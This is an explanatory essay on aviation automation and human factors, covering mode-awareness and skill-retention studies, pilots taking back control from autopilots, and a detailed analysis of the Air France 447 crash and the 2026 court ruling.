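Accident reports seldom show whether a pilot did not look at the display or looked but did not understand it. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tried to distinguish these cases in a simulator study published in 2007. *What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000) described the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions, and afterwards tested their understanding of the automation.

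The flight included events to test the pilots' monitoring. A runway change deleted the takeoff speeds from the computer, new altitude restrictions and headings took the aircraft out of the modes it had been using, and the guidance for the final descent failed. The researchers also made the mode display wrong three times, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilots would notice.

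Mumaw and Billman's clearest result concerns an event in which the display correctly showed a mode that was wrong for the flight. On a 747-400, the VNAV (vertical navigation) modes follow the height profile in the flight management computer. In VNAV PTH, the aircraft starts its descent automatically at the planned point, while in VNAV ALT it stays level. The researchers had the aircraft cruising in VNAV ALT, so it would fly past the planned descent point unless the pilot acted.

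Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH in time, and 16 (80%) did not. Nine of those 16 had looked directly at the words "VNAV ALT" and taken no action, and the other seven apparently never looked. With only 20 pilots, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but even 56% is high for experienced crews on the one aircraft type they fly. On the other planted problems too, very few of the pilots who looked at a wrong indication went on to correct it.

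Pilots who looked at the mode display but did not act may have done so for different reasons. Some may not have taken in what was in front of them, since people can stare at an instrument while thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman cite the well-known experiment in which almost half of viewers, busy following part of the action in a video, failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Other pilots may have registered "VNAV ALT" without knowing what it implied. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why, which is some evidence for this. Sarter and her colleagues concluded that all these failures occurred. Pilots watched basic flight instruments much more than the mode display, often failed to check modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes, and sometimes did not think about what they read deeply enough to see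 its consequences.

The study probably overstates how often such mistakes would go uncorrected on a real flight. It packed many events into an hour, and an experimenter sat in place of a colleague who might have spotted the mistake. A real crew would also have noticed soon after the planned descent point that the aircraft was still level, so the usual result would be no worse than a late descent. But a colleague would help only if they understood the mode better than the pilot flying, and pilots with the same training may share the same gap in knowledge.

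### How common the problem is, and what has changed

The FAA's 1996 study covered airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. Its team found concerns about mode awareness with every aircraft it examined, and saw mode awareness as a problem for the whole aviation system, including design, training and regulation.

Seventeen years later, a group of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers reviewed what had happened since. Their *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) found that investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents reviewed, though not necessarily as the only cause. Observers also rode in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Where they rated a crew's use of automation as poor or marginal during climb or descent, mode handling had contributed in more than 40% of cases.

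Manufacturers and airlines had acted on the 1996 findings. Some newer aircraft display the selected targets or modes only on the primary flight display, so that pilots check there instead of relying on the panel where they made the selection. Some airlines require crews to call out every mode change, though others consider this a distraction. Airlines also put more emphasis on modes in training. The working group judged these measures "only partially successful".

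In 2006, US regulators also revised section 25.1329, the rule for flight guidance systems, for the first time since 1964. The revised rule requires manufacturers to indicate mode transitions as well as the modes themselves. In its accompanying guidance, as Rosenkrans describes it, the FAA recommended drawing attention to a newly active mode for about ten seconds, for example with a flashing box. It also asked designers to learn from known sources of error, such as speed and heading knobs that feel alike. If the autopilot is having difficulty holding the aircraft against ice or uneven thrust, a sound may be needed to alert the crew before the autopilot disconnects, which engineers call "bark before bite".

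Making mode changes more visible is a modest improvement. Boeing aircraft already drew a green box around each new mode, and Boeing's research found that pilots still missed 30–40% of the changes. Reducing the number of modes would go further, because pilots would have less to learn and fewer transitions to miss. Boeing researchers devised a system with only seven modes for the whole flight, using labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN" that describe what the aircraft is doing. NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used software to explore every combination of modes in a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system, and found hidden modes and pilot inputs that had no effect. Progress towards simpler cockpits was slow. The 2013 working group still recommended fewer and less complex modes as a longer-term goal, and better training and procedures in the meantime. Airlines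 have good reason to want some of the existing modes, and pilots who move between old and new designs have to remember two sets of rules.

The working group also observed on normal flights that crews could call out the right modes, cross-check them as instructed and still become confused. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out in advance what each selection would make the aircraft do, and had often discussed it in more detail than the rules required. Several airlines told the group that they had overemphasised callouts at the expense of understanding how the modes related to the aircraft's path.

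A signal can therefore be correct, visible and even read aloud without being understood. Testing the reliable signal, the second part of a bounded operating regime, means checking both that the display matches the system's state and that trained users, under realistic pressure, can predict from it what the system will do. Pilots often cannot do this even with a short list of defined modes and a display built to show them. It is harder still when indications are missing or misleading, as on Air France 447. Users of an AI adviser have no established set of modes to learn.

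## Handback: returning control to the pilot

A pilot who understands what the automation is doing may still have to take over from it. In a cockpit, this handback can happen in three ways.

- The pilot disconnects the autopilot, usually with a button on the controls. Pilots do this before most landings, and because they choose the moment, they are ready for it.
- The pilot overrides the autopilot by pushing or pulling against it. Some autopilots let go when this happens, but at Nagoya the autopilot stayed on and trimmed against the first officer.
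- The system disconnects itself, typically because it has lost data that it needs. This happened on Air France 447 after ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, as Lacagnina recounts in *Sustained Stall* (2012).

Self-disconnection is the hardest on the crew, since it can come without warning and often means that something else has gone wrong too. Whichever way it happens, handback succeeds only if:

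time available > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act

The time available runs out when the aircraft reaches a state from which nobody could recover it. An airliner on final approach descends at roughly 700 feet per minute, so a fault at 1,000 feet leaves about 86 seconds before it reaches the ground, and the same fault at 100 feet leaves less than nine. The pilot's response can also change the time available. A pilot who misjudges the problem may use up the remaining time faster, while one who promptly levels the wings may gain some.

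### Why good automation makes handback harder

Automation can lengthen every term on the right-hand side. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants with some examples from cockpits, gives most of the reasons. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including the task of taking over when the automation fails.

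People are poor at watching for rare events, so an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully. Sellen and Horvitz mention an example of a hidden fault, China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985. One of the Boeing 747's engines lost power, the autopilot held the aircraft against the uneven thrust for a while, and the aircraft then plunged some 30,000 feet.

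*Diagnosing.* An operator who controls a process by hand develops, over time, a sense of its current state and what it will do next. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency starts with almost nothing. People also forget how the system works if they seldom use that knowledge, and classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it.

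Manual skill deteriorates with disuse, especially the sense of how much to move a control and when. An operator who is out of practice overcorrects, then has to work out whether the system's swings come from the fault or from their own inputs. Yet a takeover usually requires more skill than normal operation, because something unusual is happening.

Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the most operator training. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

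In one simulator study that Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning further ahead during an onboard emergency when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. They reported less planning in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft. An autopilot helps if it keeps working through an emergency, and Bainbridge's ironies of automation mostly concern the occasions when it stops.

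### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. An experimenter's colleague sat in the other seat and did what he was asked but volunteered nothing.

The pilots' instrument-scanning and hand-flying skills had held up fairly well despite years of little practice. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot flying, 23% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 15% when flying by hand without it. The differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off.

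The pilots' thinking skills had not held up. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate with older radio beacons, as all of them had learned to do in training. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged where to abandon the approach by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the permitted minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

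The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. The table gives the number of pilots, out of 16, at each stage.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Identified the fault | Strayed off altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 9 | 6 |
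| All airspeeds were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, so they spent the time diagnosing it and responding. With the false airspeeds, at least 14 pilots set off the stall warning even though they identified the fault. Half of the pilots set it off four or more times, and one did so 13 times. This was a harsh test, since no airspeed indicator in the cockpit was right and the other pilot could not help, but it was close to what the Air France crew faced.

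Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so the study cannot prove that automation caused the weakness. Their best evidence for a link came from asking the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76) and made more navigation errors (0.56). Habitual daydreaming while using automation may erode skill, or less capable pilots may daydream more.

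The result matches a much older one. In 1971, Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and found that hand-eye skills lasted while procedural and reasoning skills faded. According to Casner and colleagues, US rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. Because these rules are based on time away from the cockpit, they do not affect a pilot who flies 600 hours a year but always navigates with the computer.

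More practice is the obvious remedy, and many airlines let pilots switch off the automation occasionally to get it. Casner and colleagues thought that hand-flying to the flight director's cues was probably not enough, because the flight director still does the instrument scanning. They suggested practising the thinking skills in flight, in recurrent training or on computer-based simulators. They also suggested that pilots follow the automation more actively, though they doubted whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. Pilots who said they rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on the three faults than those who did not, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge had pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies.

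### Startle and surprise

Shock can slow the response of even a pilot with fresh skills. Researchers distinguish *startle*, a bodily stress reaction to something sudden and threatening, from *surprise*, a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening. A loud bang can startle a pilot who expected it, while an instrument that quietly goes blank can cause surprise without startle.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once expected and once unexpected. All had just practised recovering from eight upsets, including four stalls. Before the unexpected stall, the researchers told the pilots that a new part of the experiment, about sensory illusions, had begun. Just as the stall set in, they asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale placed low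 in the cockpit. Half of the pilots met the unexpected stall first, so the order did not favour either condition. The table shows how many of the 20 performed each recovery step to the researchers' standard.

| Step | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle before steering | 11 | 6 |
| Start by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Lower it enough, without a late or repeated stall warning | 10 | 5 |
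| Use the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 seconds when the pilots expected the stall to 4.1 seconds when it surprised them. Some of this delay occurred because they were looking away, although several remarked that such distractions were realistic. The errors in technique are stronger evidence of the effect of surprise. Lowering the nose is the essential step in recovering from a stall, and ten fewer pilots did it first when the stall surprised them, even though they had rehearsed it minutes earlier. All 20 still recovered, and on average they lost less than 200 feet more height than when they expected the stall. Many had also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, so more thorough training might have protected them better.

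The unexpected stall both startled and surprised the pilots, and a newer experiment tried to separate the two effects. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a shifting load of cargo. While flying, they listened to numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even. Each extra point of startle on a five-point scale slowed the clicks by 49 milliseconds, while surprise had no significant effect of its own. Going from the lowest startle score to the highest would therefore slow each click by only about a fifth of a second. The engine failure, which the pilots had to correct by hand, added about a quarter of a second and cut accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

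This does not overturn the stall result, because sorting odd numbers from even ones measures how much attention a pilot has to spare and may not capture the slower process of replacing one explanation with another. Chen and colleagues also thought their events might have been too simple to require much of this. Together, the two experiments suggest that slow reactions are less of a danger than pilots doing the wrong thing, or the right things in the wrong order, while they are still working out what has happened.

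Training can help with this. Montague, in an article for Delft University of Technology, describes a later simulator experiment by Landman that compared two groups of pilots. Those who practised responses in varied and unexpected circumstances did better than those who practised the same responses in a fixed, familiar order.

### Does more automation make failure worse?

If automation erodes the ability to take over, then more of it should make failures worse. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea on the strength of a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that four researchers, Wickens and Onnasch among them, published in 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

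The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment from less to more automated and correlated that ranking with people's performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task themselves.

The losses grew sharply where experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects the decision. In these experiments the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90. A possible explanation is that people who still choose the action themselves have to keep thinking about the situation. The result matters for AI advisers because a system that recommends a decision performs the third of the four functions in the earlier comparison of autopilots and advisers, and the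 larger losses appeared between the second and third. But the figure rests on little evidence. Only six of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis made this comparison, and only two of those, both from the same research group, measured performance after a breakdown. Just three of the 18 used experts as subjects.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation makes professionals worse at handling failures. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, with several degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks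 may not predict what happens in a control room.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computer system that guided crews through test procedures, kept working throughout. One would expect working automation to help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were. When asked directly, the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

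The objection about the valve seems right, but it narrows the lumberjack effect as well as defending it. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to argue that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly. Pilots face failures of both the aircraft and the automation. If an engine fails while the autopilot keeps flying, the nuclear study is the closer parallel, and more automation may well help. The laboratory evidence is more relevant when the autopilot itself disconnects, and it suggests that more automation makes the takeover harder. Wickens and colleagues accept that the size of the effect among trained professionals is still an open question.

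### Does control have to return to a person?

Bainbridge did not think a person was always the right fallback, as handback assumes. If a process can stop safely and cheaply, it should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so something has to stabilise it. People can work out what is happening if they have a few minutes, and when they have less, well-drilled responses may give them more time. Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that nobody should build the system if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

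Automatic landing in fog follows this logic. At 50 feet, an airliner descending at 700 feet per minute is about four seconds from the runway, roughly as long as Landman's surprised pilots took to make their first control input. A pilot who has not yet seen the runway would need longer. For landings in the worst visibility, manufacturers therefore build *fail-operational* systems, with enough independent channels that if one fails below a set height, the others complete the landing. A simpler *fail-passive* system disconnects after a failure and leaves the aircraft stable, but the pilot has to take over. Crews using one need to see the runway before they land so that they have enough time to do so.

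Emergency landing systems for small aircraft are designed for cases where the only pilot is unconscious and can't take back control, however much time is available. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, starts when a passenger presses a button or when the system detects that the pilot has stopped responding. It chooses an airport, taking account of weather, fuel and runway length, then announces the emergency landing by radio, lands and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

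These systems show that when automation reaches the limits it was designed for, the fallback can sometimes be another machine, as long as it works in the time available. A machine can handle a landing because the goal is always to bring the aircraft to a stop on a runway. Instruments can measure progress towards that goal throughout, and engineers can test the whole manoeuvre until they know how often it fails and in what conditions. Where nobody can specify the safe outcome in advance, the fallback has to be a person who is still able to do the job.

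## Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, two pilots had to take over from the autopilot of an Airbus A330 at 35,000 feet. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, although its engines and flight controls had worked all the way down. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from recorders that spent nearly two years on the seabed.

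### From cruise to stall

Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots, who took turns resting. At about 2:00 UTC, the captain left the cockpit as the aircraft neared the belt of storms around the equator. He had implicitly made the copilot in the right seat his deputy. This copilot was the pilot flying and had 2,936 flying hours. The copilot who took the captain's seat to monitor him had more than twice as many. The captain gave them no specific instructions for crossing the storms.

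An airliner's computers calculate its speed by comparing the air pressure inside forward-facing tubes, called pitot probes, with the pressure of the undisturbed air. The A330 has three heated probes, which feed separate computers. In some clouds, ice crystals can build up inside a probe faster than the heater clears them. The pressure in the tube then drops, which lowers the indicated speed, usually for a minute or two. Such clouds can exceed the conditions for which engineers have qualified the probes, so Flight 447's probes were probably outside their operating limits. Having three probes protects against a fault in one, but ice can affect all three at once because they fly through the same cloud.

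| Time | Seconds since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects and the pilot flying takes control |
| 2:10:08 | 3 | The left speed display goes wrong; autothrust disconnects at about the same time |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left speed display recovers after 29 seconds |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | A continuous stall warning begins at about 37,500 feet |
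| About 2:11:06 | 61 | All three speed displays agree again; the aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns |
| 2:11:45 | 100 | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds |
| About 2:12:17 | 132 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the warning soon returns |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recording ends |

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying moved the sidestick from side to side to level the wings and also pulled it back. The nose rose from about 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose partway, which slowed the climb but did not stop it.

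When the continuous stall warning began, the pilot applied full thrust and pulled back again. The automatic trim followed his inputs, moving the tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and remained there. Unlike at Nagoya, the trim reinforced what the pilot was doing. By the time the captain came back, the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute, and the wing was meeting the air at more than 40 degrees. The aircraft never recovered from the stall. In the last recorded second, its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon and it was falling about as fast as it was moving forward.

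### Whether there was enough time

A handback succeeds if the time available exceeds the time needed to notice, diagnose and act. The autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm and the pilot flying responded at once, so noticing took almost no time. The right action was also quick to perform. Under Airbus's drill for unreliable airspeed, a crew at this height was to switch off the automation, set climb thrust and hold the nose at 5 degrees.

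The crew had plenty of time at first. BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have gradually rolled to the left but hardly changed height. If the crew had kept the wings level and left the nose roughly where it was, they would have had reliable speed readings again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Instead, the climb used up the aircraft's speed and brought on the stall warning in 46 seconds.

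The crew then had a second, shorter period to recover from the stall. Experts considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet, according to the appeal court's list of faults in the case, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The aircraft fell through that height roughly 50 seconds after the continuous warning began. The surprised pilots in Landman's experiment made their first control input in about four seconds, so there was enough time to act.

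The pilots failed to diagnose the problem. BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a summary of its interim findings, notes that neither copilot referred to the stall warning or formally identified the stall. The captain did not identify it either. More height would have helped only if something had led them to recognise the stall during the descent.

### What the crew was not told

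The A330 lists faults on a central screen, often with the actions to take. Three seconds after the autopilot disconnected, this screen showed consequences of the speed measurement problem, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, but nothing that pointed to the problem itself. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, so a pilot could have thought the danger was flying too fast. BEA thought this might prompt a pilot to raise the nose almost by instinct.

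The flight-control computers had, in effect, detected the cause. A monitor designed to catch events such as several probes icing up triggered the change of control law and produced a maintenance message naming the pitot probes. The crew's screen showed no equivalent message. The pilot monitoring read out the messages that did appear, in no clear order, while the aircraft climbed.

The ice also corrupted the altitude reading, because the computers use speed to correct the measurement of outside air pressure. The pilot flying's display probably showed a false loss of about 300 feet and a false descent of about 600 feet per minute. His first pull on the stick may have been an attempt to correct the apparent loss of height.

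The pilots also could not easily tell how much protection they had left. The change to alternate law had removed the software limit that normally prevents a stall. A marker on the speed scale normally shows where the stall warning will start in alternate law, but it disappears when the computers reject the speed data. No instrument displayed the angle of attack. The pilot monitoring mentioned alternate law aloud, but nothing he said shows that he understood what it meant for a colleague who was pulling back on the stick. *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that Sébastien David, who led the investigation's human factors group, said the investigators did not really know how far the pilots had understood the change. Pilots practically never meet control laws other than normal law in cruise.

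The stall warning was confusing. It first sounded at 2:10:10 and 2:10:13, for less than a second each time. The second warning should have lasted longer, but false speed readings raised the threshold for the warning and probably cut it off. The pilot monitoring asked "What is that?", and BEA thought he probably considered the warning irrelevant.

Later the stall warning stopped while the stall was getting worse. The sensors for angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so the software prevents false alarms by disregarding them when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. In the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below that threshold and the software silenced a true alarm. When the pilot flying lowered the nose at about 2:12:17, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and BEA found that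 two of those restarts correlated with a nose-up input.

This reversal may help explain why the crew never recovered, but it cannot explain how they stalled, because the warning had already sounded correctly for 54 seconds while the pilot flying kept pulling back.

### The flight director

The A330's flight director displays its steering bars only when at least two of the three sets of air data agree. Otherwise the bars disappear, but the flight director stays switched on. The bars return automatically once two sets have agreed for about a second, even if both are wrong, as can happen when two probes are iced.

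When the bars reappear in this way, the flight director is in vertical speed mode, and its target is the aircraft's rate of climb or descent at that moment. The BEA worked out when the bars were visible and which mode was active.

| Bars visible | Vertical target |
|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold the cruising height |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruising height |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
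| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

The flight director bars also appeared for about a second at 2:13:57, in a mode that the recorder did not capture. Nobody had selected the target climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute. The pilot flying had put the aircraft into a steep climb, and the flight director then displayed guidance for continuing it. From 2:10:47, the bars were visible for almost all of the continuous stall warning, with a target that the aircraft could no longer reach. A pilot who followed them would have kept the nose up, when the only way to recover from the stall was to lower it.

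The BEA found that the flight director bars became more credible because they vanished and came back without any action by the crew, and that they may have influenced the pilot flying. This is plausible, because if a display goes blank when its data are bad, a pilot will naturally take its return as a sign that the data are good. Pilots also follow these bars for most of a normal flight, and Air France's manual told them to do so whenever the flight director was on.

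Nobody can show that the pilot flying followed the flight director bars. He never mentioned them, and the recorder did not store the speed on his side, so BEA could only estimate the bars' position for part of the climb. He had begun pulling back before 2:10:26, when the bars first called for a climb, so they may have encouraged him to continue but did not prompt him to start.

The unreliable-airspeed drill would have removed this influence, because one of its first steps is to switch off the flight director. But crews had to recognise the situation before they would use the drill, and the flight director's bars made the situation look more normal than it was.

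### How other crews fared

The BEA studied 13 other flights on which A330s or the related A340s showed unreliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them. In every case the aircraft stayed within its flight envelope and the crew was later able to use the autopilot again. The longest continuous loss of reliable speed readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings.

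BEA found no sign that any of these crews had applied the official drill for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not identify the problem correctly. The flight directors reappeared on every flight, which suggests that nobody had switched them off. The stall warning sounded on nine flights. In a partly overlapping set of 17 crew reports, many pilots said that the warning had surprised them and that they tended to disbelieve it.

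Several of the Air France 447 crew's failures were therefore common ones. The other crews flew on safely because they gave priority to flying the aircraft, and either held a normal cruising attitude or descended. The flight director bars probably did them less harm on reappearing, because an aircraft that is nearly level at that moment gets a target close to level flight.

The first pull on the stick also had a precedent. In 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, and both pilots raised the nose, one of them with the stick fully back. But when the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward hard. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its original height, although the ride was violent enough to leave people briefly weightless.

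Thirteen safe outcomes are too few to show that crews could be relied on to cope. Even if one such event in five ended in disaster, there would be about a 5% chance of 13 in a row without one. The true risk was probably lower, since BEA knew of several other events that it lacked the data to study. The 13 events also gave good reason to doubt that crews would use the procedure written for them.

### Piloting, training, design and the probes

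BEA's human factors group asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way. Another crew would often have been startled at first, neglected the drill and distrusted the stall warning, but would almost certainly not have made the long series of nose-up inputs. The main difference between this flight and the 13 others is how the pilots flew.

BEA could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling back. Its possible explanations included that he was absorbed in controlling the roll, overloaded, or carrying out an earlier plan to climb out of the cloud. He had wanted to climb for more than half an hour, but the captain had not taken up the idea. BEA ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty. The pilot monitoring could not easily see his inputs, because the two sidesticks are not linked and hand movements are hard to make out at night. At 2:11:37 the pilot monitoring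 took control without announcing it, and the pilot flying silently took it back almost immediately.

Poor training made these mistakes more likely. All three pilots had practised an unreliable airspeed exercise in the simulator during the previous year or so, but the copilots had never practised it, or trained to fly by hand, at high altitude. Pilots at low altitude mainly fear hitting the ground, which encourages them to climb. But in cruise, the A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. Air France had also split Airbus's procedure into two and reserved the immediate drill for cases where the fault dangerously affected the flight, so a crew in level cruise could reasonably think the drill did not apply to them. Crews had also not been trained to work as two copilots while the captain rested.

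The case for blaming the displays is strong, but a clearer message alone may not have been enough. The Cour d'appel de Paris held that a general message explaining the fault in its first seconds would have enabled the crew to react properly. Yet nearly all the pilots in Casner's simulator study identified their false airspeeds and set off the stall warning anyway. A message would have helped most if it had led directly to a drill the crew had practised until it was automatic.

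Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, warned that technology tempts people to build systems that their operators cannot understand. The changing control laws and the stall warning that came back at the wrong moment fit this description. But responding safely to the original fault took little understanding of the system. A pilot only had to know one pitch angle and one thrust setting, and hold them for a minute.

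The probes are the simplest explanation, because without the ice there would have been no emergency. Air France crews had reported similar events in 2008 and 2009, and Airbus knew of the problem. Elish (2019) mentions in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the probes were being replaced, but those on this aircraft had not been. The BEA found that the information available to pilots about earlier incidents had not been enough to make them treat iced probes as a threat in cruise.

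Airbus had kept the fault in the "major" class of failures. The next class up, "hazardous", includes failures that leave a crew too overloaded to be relied on, so the choice between the two classes depends partly on how well crews are expected to cope. Boeing later made a similar assumption when it classified MCAS, and in both cases many crews had not been prepared to respond as the manufacturer expected.

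The autopilot handed back control immediately and with a loud warning, leaving the pilots with a controllable aircraft and enough time to respond. The accident happened mainly because pilots were poorly prepared for handback, although the errors of the pilot flying also contributed. Those errors were unusual, but training and procedures are partly meant to guard against unusual errors, and the 13 other crews had survived largely without help from either.

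### Who was held answerable

Accident investigators do not assign blame, but Rosenkrans quotes Jean-Paul Troadec, then director of BEA, as saying that many people had expected its investigation to do so. American news coverage of the 2012 final report focused on the pilots, according to Elish. She noted that a CNN story led with the crew's loss of "cognitive control of the situation" and mentioned the known probe problem only in its second half.

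Elish used the accident to illustrate what she calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. She also pointed to a gap in certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it disconnects as designed and gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot and machine together then fail, only the pilot is left to blame.

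Elish's idea fits the press coverage of Air France 447 better than it fits what happened in the cockpit. The pilots had full control of the aircraft, which responded to their inputs, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. They lacked practice and a clear explanation of the fault. Her argument is also about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

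French courts took 17 years to find Airbus and Air France guilty over the 2009 crash. Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent both companies to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted them in April 2023. It found some acts of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

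Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. The court found these faults:

- Airbus had provided no message explaining the fault, had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident, had underrated the seriousness of the failure, and had been slow to inform airlines.
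- Air France had not trained its pilots properly for this situation, and had made too little use of its own crews' reports of iced probes.

The two courts differed mainly over causation. The appeal court found that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. That finding requires a judgement about what these pilots would have done with better training, information or displays, which nobody can test. The other 13 flights support both sides, because their crews coped with much the same displays but did not use the procedure.

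The appeal court expressly rejected the argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident. France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) quotes it as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is coherent as a statement of criminal liability, because the pilots were dead and only the companies were on trial, but it would go too far as an account of what caused the crash, since BEA used a simulation to attribute the climb mainly to the pilot's inputs. The pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

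The conviction is evidence against the idea that the operator always gets the blame, but not against Elish's narrower claim. She expected moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before slower inquiries have traced the other causes. On the day of the ruling, Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it was appealing to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews questions of law and does not retry the facts. Air France said it would also appeal. The convictions will not be final until the court has ruled.

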